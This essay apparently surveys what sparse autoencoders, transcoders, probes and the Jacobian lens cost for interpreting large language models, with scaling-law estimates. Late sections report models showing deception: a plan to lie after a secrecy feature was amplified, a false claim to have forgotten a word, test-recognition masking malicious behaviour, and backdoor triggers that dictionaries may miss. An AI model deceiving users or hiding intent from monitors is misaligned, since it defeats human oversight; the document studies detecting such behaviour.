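Nearly all the compute went into training dictionaries, and running Gemma 2 9B on 8 billion tokens took only about 0.2% of the total. Lieberum and colleagues report that training a dictionary with 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations on eight of Google's TPU v3 chips, an older design. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day. The 9B model has 126 sites, so training five versions of the dictionary at each would take 630 such runs. The runs don't depend on each other, so a company with enough chips can do them all at once, and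 the calendar time depends on how many chips the interpretability team gets.

Data handling was a larger part of the work than the amount of computation suggests. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations (22.5 petabytes), which Google DeepMind compares to a million copies of English Wikipedia, because keeping them for weeks was at least ten times cheaper than computing them again. Training a single dictionary for the 9B model required more than a gibibyte of data per second to keep the chips busy, so the team set up shared servers that let several runs use each read from disk.

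Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models used about a tenth of its research compute in 2024. A developer with the same split could devote compute equal to 15% of every final run to dictionaries, and this would be only about 1.5% of its research compute. That is still a significant amount, and an interpretability team would have to argue for it, but providing it is far from impossible.

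### The suites that followed

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides interpretability tools for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data, five times as much as the first Gemma Scope. The trained tools have over a trillion parameters in total, more than 20 times as many as the five models combined, which have about 44 billion.

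Much of the growth came from training more kinds of dictionary at more places in each model. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe sparse autoencoders at three sites in every layer, transcoders for every layer, and versions of both for the chat-tuned models. They made the chat versions by briefly retraining the originals, which takes less compute than starting again. They also saved compute by training dictionaries with a million features for only four layers of each model. The dictionaries that cover every layer have 16,000 or 256,000 features.

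Other suites cover less. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for three Qwen3 models on 14 Nvidia H20 GPUs. They covered three sites in every layer of the two smaller models, but only one site in the first nine of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers. They work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, so even a large AI company may run such a project on only a few GPUs. They say that training such suites takes a lot of computation, and they plan to release the remaining layers later. The model's size alone doesn't prevent covering every layer, since the Qwen team covered all 36 in the base version of Qwen3-8B.

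### Tools that span layers

When a model builds up one feature gradually over several layers, separate dictionaries for those layers list it several times, as if it were several features. A cross-layer transcoder avoids this because each of its features reads from the activations at one layer and helps to reproduce the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. Lindsey and colleagues used one for their attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. McDougall and colleagues confirmed on Gemma 3 1B that cross-layer transcoders give simpler graphs than separate transcoders, with fewer features needed to account for the same share of the influence on the output.

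The drawback is the number of connections. In a model with $L$ layers, a feature in the first layer needs $L$ output directions, a feature in the second needs $L-1$, and so on down to one. With $m$ features per layer, the total number of parameters is

$$P_{\text{cross}} \approx dm\left(L + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\right)$$

The first term is for reading and the second for writing. Separate transcoders would need only $2dmL$, so the cross-layer tool is larger by a factor of $(L+3)/4$, or about 7 for the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B and 16 for the 61 layers of Kimi K2. Doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the size of the cross-layer tool, and also the arithmetic if the software multiplies every matrix in full.

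Most of that arithmetic is wasted, because ordinary software multiplies the output directions of inactive features by zero. In Gemma Scope 2, the cross-layer transcoders have 256,000 or 512,000 features, of which only 50 or 150 are meant to be active on a given token. McDougall and colleagues used sparse kernels, low-level routines that fetch only the output directions of active features. The software still has to check which features are active at every layer, but that work grows only in proportion to the number of layers, so the total arithmetic becomes roughly linear in $L$.

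Sparse kernels don't reduce the number of parameters. A feature that is inactive on one token may be active on the next, so every output direction has to stay in memory. For Kimi K2, a cross-layer transcoder with 115,000 features per layer would have about 1.6 trillion parameters, more than Kimi K2 itself. At two bytes each, they would take up 3.2 terabytes, and training needs several times that for the records it keeps on each parameter. McDougall and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the output directions across many chips. They also started each cross-layer tool from single-layer dictionaries they had already trained. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. For the others, they trained a related tool on four selected layers, which has 10 pairs of layers to connect, compared with 1,953 for all 62 layers of the 27B model.

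The compute would be manageable even without sparse kernels. Training the Kimi K2 example in full on 3 billion tokens would take about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or 1% of pretraining compute. Memory and communication between chips are harder problems, but a company that can train a trillion-weight model already has the hardware and staff to solve such problems, whereas most outside researchers do not.

Growth with the square of the layer count has also been less of a problem in practice than it sounds, because developers have made models larger mainly by means other than adding layers. Kimi K2, for example, has 38 times as many weights as Gemma 3 27B but one fewer layer.

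### Whether the relative cost rises with model size

Sharkey and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that dictionaries would probably be expensive to train relative to the model, because at each layer they typically have more parameters than the model does. They left open whether this relative cost grows faster or slower than model size. They also noted that no public project had yet covered every site in a model.

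The formulas narrow the question down. Let $P$ now stand for the parameters of all the dictionaries together, and $T_{\text{pre}}$ for the number of pretraining tokens. Dividing the cost of the dictionaries by the cost of pretraining gives

$$\frac{2NT + 6PT}{6NT_{\text{pre}}} = \frac{T}{T_{\text{pre}}}\left(\frac{1}{3} + \frac{P}{N}\right)$$

Sharkey and colleagues were right that $P/N$ is usually above one, but the fraction in front of the bracket is tiny because a dictionary is trained on billions of tokens and the model was trained on trillions. A set of dictionaries with three times as many parameters as Kimi K2 has active would therefore take less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain the model.

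So the relative cost rises with model size only if $P/N$ or $T/T_{\text{pre}}$ does. A standard model that uses all its weights has about $12Ld^2$ of them in its layers. Dictionaries at one site per layer, each with $e$ times as many features as the model's width, have $2eLd^2$ parameters in total. $L$ and $d$ cancel, so $P/N$ is about $e/6$ for a model of any size, or about 2.7 when $e = 16$.

In *Qwen-Scope*, for example, the Qwen team trained dictionaries for every layer of seven models. The table gives the size of a full set for four of them, calculated from the published dimensions. The last model appears twice because it has both a standard and a wide set.

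| Model | Active parameters | Parameters in one set of dictionaries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 3.8 billion | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 19 billion | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 54 billion | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, standard set | 3 billion | 6.4 billion | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, wide set | 3 billion | 26 billion | 8.6 |

The ratio hardly changes from the smallest model to the 27-billion-weight one because the Qwen team chose to use 16 features per unit of width. This choice doesn't show that 16 is enough for a large model. The last row gives reason to doubt that it is, because the team added dictionaries four times as wide for its mixture-of-experts models to capture finer distinctions. These models are cheap to train for their size because each token uses few of the weights, but the knowledge they store may depend more on the total number of weights.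 If the number of features also grows with that total, the move to mixtures of experts makes dictionaries more expensive relative to training the model.

The evidence is mixed on whether the ratio of dictionary-training tokens to pretraining tokens rises or falls as models grow. Lieberum and colleagues set the number of tokens by dictionary size, so dictionaries of the same size got the same number for the 2B and 9B models. Under that rule, the ratio falls as developers pretrain on more text. In Goodfire's experience, tens of millions of tokens are enough for small models, but a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking needs billions. Pretraining datasets have not grown a hundredfold between models of those sizes, so under Goodfire's rule the ratio rises, although from a very low starting point.

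If a team applies the same recipe to a larger model, the relative cost stays about level or falls. If it wants dictionaries of the same quality, the cost probably rises, because Gao and colleagues found that larger models need more features to reach the same accuracy. The cost could rise a lot before dictionaries became unaffordable. With 3 billion training tokens, dictionaries for all 61 layers of Kimi K2 would cost as much as its pretraining only if each had about 190 million features.

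## How the cost rises as coverage becomes more complete

Larger dictionaries need more training text, because training can't produce a feature for a concept that hardly ever appears in the text. The break-even figure of 190 million features per layer assumed that 3 billion tokens are enough for a dictionary of any size, which would be only 16 tokens per feature. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for their GPT-4 dictionary of nearly 17 million features, or about 2,400 per feature. At that ratio, dictionaries for all 61 layers of Kimi K2 would cost as much as its pretraining with only about 15 million features each.

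A first dictionary takes little compute to train because it is small and mostly captures common concepts. Extending it to rare concepts takes more features and more text, and the compute needed grows with the product of the two.

### Why rare concepts appear last

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. To test whether a dictionary had a feature for a concept, they gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation identified that specific concept. Sonnet can list every London borough and name streets in many of them, but in the largest dictionary the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

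The team then looked at 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name occurs in text like the dictionaries' training data. Common elements almost always had a feature and rare ones usually didn't. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, meaning those that activate at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million live features, so its threshold was a little below one mention per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features for an even chance.

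If each concept also has to appear some fixed number of times during training, the amount of text must grow in proportion to the number of features $M$. Training compute is proportional to features times tokens, so

$$C_{\text{train}} \propto M \times T \propto M^2$$

and capturing concepts ten times rarer costs a hundred times as much. A billion-feature dictionary for one layer of Kimi K2, with GPT-4's ratio of tokens to features, would take nearly 70 times the compute of the model's pretraining. Gao and colleagues measured a gentler increase on GPT-4, where the tokens needed grew roughly as $M^{0.65}$. That makes a tenfold larger dictionary 45 times as expensive instead of 100. They expect this trend to break, because if it continued, the number of tokens that train each feature would shrink towards zero.

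Templeton and colleagues thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than exist in the middle layer alone. They believed that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model did. They had no estimate of how many features exist, so this was a judgement rather than a calculation. They concluded that the field needs far more efficient algorithms.

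However, Anthropic observed that a concept without its own feature may still be visible through a combination of others. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Anthropic also found that 65% of the features in its largest dictionary were dead, so they never activated in the sample. Much of that waste was avoidable, because Gao and colleagues changed the training procedure and had only 7% dead features. Their dictionary was half the size of Anthropic's but had more live features.

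### The scaling law for GPT-4

Diminishing returns also show up in how accurately a dictionary reconstructs activations. Gao and colleagues measured this with a normalised error,

$$L = \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and always guessing the average scores 1. Subtracting $L$ from 1 gives the share of variance explained, which was at least 65% for each of the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries.

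For one layer of GPT-4, they found that the lowest error achievable with a given amount of compute followed

$$L = 0.09 + 0.056\, C^{-0.084}$$

$C$ is the compute used to train the dictionary, as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The 0.09 is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited compute if the formula held. The experiments covered values of $C$ from about a billionth to a hundred-thousandth, so the last two rows of this table are extrapolations.

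| $C$ | Error from the formula | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.41 | Tested range |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.31 | Tested range |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.237 | Tested range |
| 10⁻³ | 0.19 | Extrapolation |
| 1 | 0.146 | Extrapolation |

For a single layer, increasing the compute from a hundred-thousandth of what GPT-4's pretraining used to the full amount would reduce the error only from 0.237 to 0.146. Each tenfold increase removes about 18% of the error that more compute can reduce, so halving that part takes about 3,800 times as much compute.

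The number in the bottom row deserves little trust because it is extrapolated five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Gao and colleagues also fitted a second formula, for dictionaries trained until they stop improving, in which the floor depends on how many features may be active at once. This floor is about 0.20 for 32 active features and 0.16 for 512. The extrapolated 0.146 is below both, so the two formulas can't both hold that far out for dictionaries this sparse. The team had not expected a floor, but added one because the formula fitted the data much better with it. They suggested that some of the activation might be noise or have a structure that a dictionary can't express.

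Across the GPT-4 family, increasing the dictionary size reduced the error more slowly in larger models, so returns diminish fastest in the models that people most want to understand.

### Curved features and the unexplained remainder

Some of the features in a larger dictionary only divide up concepts that a smaller one already had. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. The extra features may add useful detail, but *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) analyses how such splitting could use up most of a dictionary.

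Some concepts don't fit on a single direction. The days of the week, for example, may lie on a circle, with the activation moving along the curve from Monday to Sunday. Michaud and colleagues call such a concept a feature manifold. A sparse autoencoder can only add up straight directions, so it approximates the curve with several features that each cover a short arc. More features shorten the arcs and slightly improve the fit. If the concept is very common, that slight improvement can reduce the total error more than a first feature for some rare concept would, and training will then add features for the common concept instead of the rare one.

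Their model treats training as a choice of how many features $n_i$ to give each concept $i$, so as to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i)$$

where $p_i$ is how often the concept occurs and $L_i(n_i)$ is the error left on it. Suppose that frequency falls with a concept's rank as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the error on each concept falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary, $M$. When $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as $M^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only 5.4 times as many concepts. The authors also simulated a case in which only the most common concept was a manifold. With a small enough $\beta$, a dictionary of 100 million features found just 3 million concepts.

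It is unclear whether real dictionaries behave like this, because Michaud and colleagues do not know $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for real models. Some of their experiments suggest that dictionaries may not. When they trained dictionaries on artificial manifolds whose points varied in distance from the centre as well as in direction, the error soon stopped falling, which would leave the remaining features free for other concepts.

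At least one real dictionary has misallocated its capacity, though the example involves a single direction rather than a curve. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment by Braun and colleagues (2024) on a direction along which activations varied greatly. Changing it had no real effect on the model's behaviour after the first token. An ordinary dictionary had 593 features for this direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output had two.

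Curvature in the activations may also account for part of the floor. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The error fell faster with dictionary size in some layers than in others, and the curvature of a layer's activations predicted this rate better than the layer's depth did. They then trained dictionaries on 150 artificial datasets. The number of dimensions mostly determined how fast the error fell, and curvature mostly determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary. The dictionaries reconstructed perfectly flat data almost without error.

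The evidence from real models is more limited. Only six layers had enough dictionary sizes to estimate a floor, and although the more curved layers had higher floors, Zaher and colleagues don't claim that this error would remain however large the dictionary became. Their results give a reason to think that the GPT-4 law is optimistic for other layers. Gao and colleagues fitted that law at a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. In Gemma 2, the error fell faster near that depth than in the middle layers as the dictionary grew. Templeton and colleagues expected to find the most interesting abstract features in the middle of a model.

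A low error doesn't guarantee that a dictionary has found the right features, either. Shi and colleagues report a test by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and trained dictionaries with 3,200 features on those activations. Two common types of dictionary explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the directions. When some directions were much more common than others, the dictionaries matched 7 to 9% of them, almost all among the most common. Real activations have more structure, so these percentages may not apply to them. But the test shows that explaining 76% of the variance, the figure for GPT-4 at $C = 10^{-5}$, doesn't mean finding 76% of the concepts.

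The unexplained part could also matter more than its size suggests. Shi and colleagues describe work by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) that isolated a component accounting for only 6 to 7% of the variance in the activations for a concept. When the researchers swapped this component for another concept's, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else. The study didn't test whether dictionaries miss this component, so it doesn't show that the unexplained part is important, only that it could be.

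### What diminishing returns rule out

According to the argument from diminishing returns, each further step towards a complete dictionary costs more than the last, so a complete account of a frontier model will stay out of reach and interpretability will therefore fail to keep pace. The first inference, that a complete account will stay out of reach, is sound for today's dictionaries. Even if the number of concepts were known, the cost of capturing rare ones rises with the square of their rarity and would soon exceed any realistic budget. A floor on the dictionary's error would also leave something unexplained regardless of spending. A safety plan that needs every feature can't rely on this method without a large gain in efficiency.

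Explaining most of a layer's variance takes far less compute than explaining the rest, so the second inference doesn't follow. A hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute explains about 76% of the variance in one layer, and increasing that compute 100,000-fold would add about nine percentage points. A team looking for particular features needs to know whether it can find them with little compute.

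Templeton and colleagues point out that a model's training text is full of betrayal, flattery and killer robots, so a model should learn these concepts whether or not it ever acts on them. Their 1-million-feature dictionary had features for secrecy, sycophantic praise and insecure code. When they amplified the secrecy feature, Claude's written reasoning included a plan to lie to the user. Their 34-million-feature dictionary had features for treacherous turns, for biding one's time while hiding one's strength, and for biological weapons, though some of these may have counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

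One case is especially encouraging because nobody had to guess the right concept beforehand. The team asked Claude to forget a word, which it can't do, and Claude replied that it had. One of the features active just before the answer represented internal conflict, and it again came from the smallest dictionary. Amplifying this feature made Claude reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget it. A probe for internal conflict might also have worked, but someone would first have had to think of training one.

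Still, a feature that responds to text about deception is different from one that shows when the model itself is deceiving someone. Templeton and colleagues stress this, and say they didn't show any of the features to be useful for safety. Their dictionaries' training text also contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. That may matter less than it seems, because features did carry over from text to images, and the one for insecure code responded both to vulnerable code and to general discussion of vulnerabilities. Gao and colleagues trained the GPT-4 dictionary on passages of 64 tokens, which they admit may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. A plan that an agent pursues over several pages would be hard to recognise in a passage of that length.

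A dictionary is also more likely to capture general concepts, such as biological weapons, than specific ones, such as one step in making a particular pathogen, because general concepts appear more often in text. A secret trigger an attacker has planted in a model might not appear in the dictionary's training text at all. The feature for backdoors in Claude 3 Sonnet activates on discussions of backdoors and pictures of hidden cameras, but the study does not show that it would activate when a backdoor in the model itself is triggered.

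Even a feature that appears early may become less reliable as the dictionary grows. A general feature can stop activating on cases that a more specific feature now covers, a problem called absorption. A deception feature might fail to activate on financial fraud because fraud has its own feature. Shi and colleagues report that when Karvonen and colleagues (2025) enlarged dictionaries for two small models from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, absorption got worse in all but one of the seven dictionary types they tested, even though reconstruction improved in every type. A team that wants to catch every instance of one concept may therefore be better off with a smaller dictionary, or may have to monitor a group of features.

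Researchers can also make a concept less rare by changing the text they train the dictionary on. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a concept has to be common in the model's training text or only in the dictionary's, because the two were so similar. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), cites work that made rare concepts easier to recover by combining specialised sampling of the training text with an objective that gives rare cases more weight. A team worried about biological weapons could therefore fill the dictionary's training text with biology instead of paying for a billion features. This only helps with dangers that someone can describe well enough to collect text about, and a team with such a collection already has much of what it needs to train a probe.

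## Cheaper dictionaries, and methods that need none

Researchers have tried to lower these costs by training dictionaries more cheaply, reading models without a dictionary, and building models that are readable from the start. Cheaper training helps, but not enough to offset the rising cost of capturing rare concepts. Skipping the dictionary saves far more, although each method leaves something out. Models built to be readable are still small or expensive.

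### Reusing activations

The largest dictionary projects store petabytes of activations. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, asked how many of those activations need to be distinct. A team could save a smaller set, called a buffer, and train on it repeatedly. If training uses $N$ activations in total, counting repeats, and the buffer holds $U$, each stored activation is used $N/U$ times and storage falls by the same factor.

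Training a dictionary repeatedly on the same buffer can't help it learn a feature that never appears there. If a feature appears on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and tokens were independent, a buffer of $U$ activations would miss it with probability $(1-p)^U$. A buffer of 20 million activations would miss a feature that appears once in 10 million tokens about 14% of the time.

The researchers trained 96 dictionaries on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, one for each combination of four dictionary sizes, three training budgets and eight buffer sizes. For every dictionary size and budget, reconstruction improved quickly as the buffer grew and then levelled off. The table shows results for the largest budget, 1.28 billion activations, which would take 9.54 tebibytes to store in full. A buffer counts as sufficient if the share of variance its dictionary explains is within half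 a percentage point of the best result for that dictionary size.

| Features | Smallest sufficient buffer | Storage | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million activations | 153 GiB | 64 times |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 305 GiB | 32 times |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 610 GiB | 16 times |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 1.19 TiB | 8 times |

Across all three budgets, the reduction was between 8 and 64 times. Larger buffers made little difference to how well an AI model could explain the features or how well probes worked on them. The size of the reduction depends on the tolerance. At the middle budget, tightening the tolerance from half a point to a quarter of a point lowered the largest dictionary's reduction from 8 times to 4.

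Koriagin and colleagues summarise the value of repetition with an effective number of activations,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right], \qquad R = \frac{N}{U} - 1$$

where $R$ is the number of repeats after the first pass. While $R$ is well below $R^*$, a repeated activation is almost as useful as a new one. Far above it, further repeats add almost nothing. The fitted $R^*$ falls by about 31% each time the dictionary doubles in size, so larger dictionaries benefit from fewer repeats.

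This limits how much reuse can help with the most expensive dictionaries. Every row of the table works out to about 1,200 different activations per feature. If that ratio held for OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary, which has nearly 17 million features, the buffer would need about 20 billion activations, half of the 40 billion that OpenAI used. The experiments stop far short of that size. They cover models of up to 8 billion weights, with one training run per setting, and don't measure training time.

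Reusing activations also reduces how much text the model has to process, but the effect on total compute depends on how many layers the team covers. In the earlier example of Kimi K2, with 115,000 features per layer and 3 billion tokens, running the model takes about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and training the dictionary for a single layer takes about 3 × 10¹⁹. Using each activation eight times would cut the total for that layer by about three quarters. If the team covers all 61 layers, training the dictionaries takes most of the compute, so the same reuse would save only about 9%.

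### Sharing dictionaries and using fewer bits

Neighbouring layers often have similar activations, so one dictionary may work for several of them. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) measured the average angle between the activations of different layers, grouped the most similar layers, and trained one dictionary per group. If running the model takes $A$ units of compute and training a dictionary takes $T$, replacing $L$ single-layer dictionaries with $G$ shared ones reduces the total compute from $A + LT$ to $A + GT$.

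On three small models with 160 million to 1 billion weights, sharing dictionaries between layers cut training compute by up to 50%, with slightly worse reconstruction. Giving every layer its own smaller dictionary also saves compute, but sharing worked better for the same compute. In the largest of the three models, replacing the real activations with the reconstruction raised prediction error by 6.4% with shared dictionaries and by 8.1% with smaller ones. Choosing the groups carefully mattered less than sharing. Evenly spaced groups came within 0.2 percentage points of the chosen groups in the two larger models and did better in the smallest. Sharing also leaves fewer features to name, which may eventually matter more than the saved compute.

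Memory is another constraint. For each parameter, training has to store four numbers, which are the parameter itself, its gradient and two running averages that the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) uses to choose its next step. A dictionary with a million features for Gemma 2 2B has about 4.8 billion parameters. At four bytes per number, training it would take about 77 gigabytes, leaving little room on a large GPU for the model and its activations.

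chanind-goodfire, in *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, tested eleven ways of storing these numbers with fewer bits, using one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B. Halving the precision of the parameters from 32 to 16 bits cost almost nothing in quality. Reducing the running averages to 8 bits also looked free on a benchmark of 113 classification tasks, but this missed a serious problem. On tokens with unusually large activations, such as the first token of a text, the reconstruction error in Gemma was 23 times as large as at full precision.

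Stochastic rounding avoided most of that damage. It rounds up or down at random, so small updates add up instead of vanishing. The error fell to about twice the full-precision level, and training took less than 2% longer. Some damage to rare inputs remains, and a safety team should care about rare inputs more than most users do.

Using 8-bit averages and recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them makes room for 1,048,576 features on one Nvidia H100 alongside the model. This run lasted only 200 steps, to show that training works at that size. chanind-goodfire tested quality only up to half as many features. At the measured speed, training on the 16 billion tokens that Google DeepMind used for its million-feature dictionaries would take about 35 days on that GPU and cost around $2,500 at $3 per GPU-hour, which many university groups could afford. Kimi K2's activations are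 about three times as wide, so the same GPU would hold roughly a third as many features for it.

At 262,144 features, where full precision still fits, the low-precision version also ran 1.4 times as fast. If this speed-up multiplied with the 50% saving from shared dictionaries, the cost of training would fall by a factor of 2.8. But when cost grows with the square of the number of features, the same budget would then train a dictionary only about 1.7 times as large, so a developer that couldn't afford a billion-feature dictionary before still couldn't.

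### Probes and steering directions

A probe avoids most of these costs because it has few parameters. For one layer of Kimi K2, a linear probe has 7,168 weights, one for each number in the activation. At the speed Goodfire reached when collecting activations, one machine with eight GPUs would process 10,000 labelled texts of 500 tokens each in about six minutes, for less than $3. Fitting the probe then takes seconds.

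Running the probe takes about 14,000 operations per token, while running Kimi K2 takes about 65 billion, so a developer could run thousands of probes on every conversation with almost no effect on its computing bill. Finding a steering direction costs about as much as training a probe, and applying it takes only one addition for each number in the model's activation vector.

Probing raw activations also works better than using a dictionary on some tasks. In chanind-goodfire's tests on Gemma 2 2B, probes on the raw activations reached an average AUROC of 0.926. Probes limited to a handful of dictionary features scored between 0.77 and 0.79, and making the dictionary 16 times larger didn't help. The comparison is uneven, because the raw probe could use every number in the activation. But a team that only wants to detect a known property has little reason to limit its probe to a few dictionary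 features.

The labelled examples are the expensive part, and for a property such as "the model is hiding its intentions", reliable ones may not exist.

Cheap methods can also quickly produce false findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, so it found regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A team can guard against this by repeating its analysis on a random network, which adds only minutes of computing for a probe.

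### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method that needs neither labels nor a dictionary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into a list of words the model is inclined to use, now or later in the text. It improves on the older logit lens, which treats every activation as if it came from the last layer and so gives meaningless readings in earlier layers.

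The researchers ask how a small change to an activation at layer $\ell$ would change the final layer's activations, at the same token and all later ones. For one prompt the answer is a table of numbers called a Jacobian. They average it over token positions and over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. Averaging helps separate a direction's general meaning from its particular use in a single prompt. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's own final step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. They take the highest-scoring tokens as the reading.

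Fitting the lens takes little compute. An exact calculation needs one backward pass through the model for each number in the activation, and each pass gives results for every layer. With 1,000 prompts of 256 tokens (an assumed length), fitting a lens for Kimi K2 would take about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 1/25,000 of the compute used to pretrain it. That is less than it took to run Goodfire's text through the model for a single-layer dictionary. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation, uses one Apple M3 Max computer to run the method on models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights.

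Scoring Kimi K2's full 160,000-token vocabulary at one layer takes nearly 4% as much computation as the model uses to process the token. Doing this at all 61 layers would take more than twice as much computation as running the model. A team can avoid most of this by reading only a few layers or checking only for selected words.

The readings can contain thoughts that the model doesn't write down. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read buggy code, the lens showed that it had detected the bug. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared, a sign that the model recognised the test. Removing the directions for these words from the activations could bring out malicious behaviour that was otherwise absent. Ordinary testing fails in such cases, and the lens didn't require anyone to train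 a detector for them beforehand.

However, the method covers only part of the model. Each direction corresponds to a single token, so the basic version has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens to write. The readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. The lens detects only content that the model could put into words, and most of the model's features fall outside that set. When researchers suppress everything the lens reads, a model can still parse text, write fluently and make many automatic inferences, so a harmful habit that works automatically might never appear in a reading.

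Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, refined the method within months. They found that some token positions add enough noise to corrupt the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group, and learns how much weight to give each one, which in practice mostly discards the bad groups. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it takes no more compute to use. In their preliminary tests, it was better than the original lens at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

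### Reading the neurons themselves

Neurons come with the model, so a team that can read them doesn't need to train anything. In the October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern language models can be read this way. Many neurons that seem to combine unrelated things grew from a single origin. One began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result could take it for an arbitrary mixture.

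The essay's main figures are shares of neuron poles in a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. In most recent models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Each sign is called a pole, and the two poles push the model's activation in opposite directions. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that another 7% have two related jobs. About 2–4% remain unexplained.

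In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started judged only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. It would be wrong to conclude that readable neurons have become 50 times as common, because almost everything about the comparison changed:

- The 2023 project scored whole neurons. A neuron with one job when positive and another when negative has two jobs, but each of its poles has one.
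- In 2023 a neuron counted only if an AI-written explanation predicted its activations well. The 2026 audit asks whether a pole has one main job, which is easier to satisfy.
- The 2023 project studied GPT-2, with the tools of the time. The 2026 audit used a much newer model and better tools.

Even in the new audit, the result depends on what the auditor counts as one job. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to sea voyages and steam engines in general, which an auditor could count as one job or several. Cammarata says the single score is only a rough guide, and included it because early reviewers wanted a number.

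A companion study gives firmer evidence, though for only one model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts. When they switched off the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations on each token, prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Using AI-written descriptions of neurons, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. But the comparison passages were random text, and it is much easier to tell a strongly activating passage from a random one than from a similar passage that leaves the neuron inactive. Zimmermann and colleagues found that people's scores fell sharply when the test images were less extreme.

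Within weeks, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and counted the neurons each model had to keep. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In the Qwen3 family, the number rose from 31,000 to 187,000.

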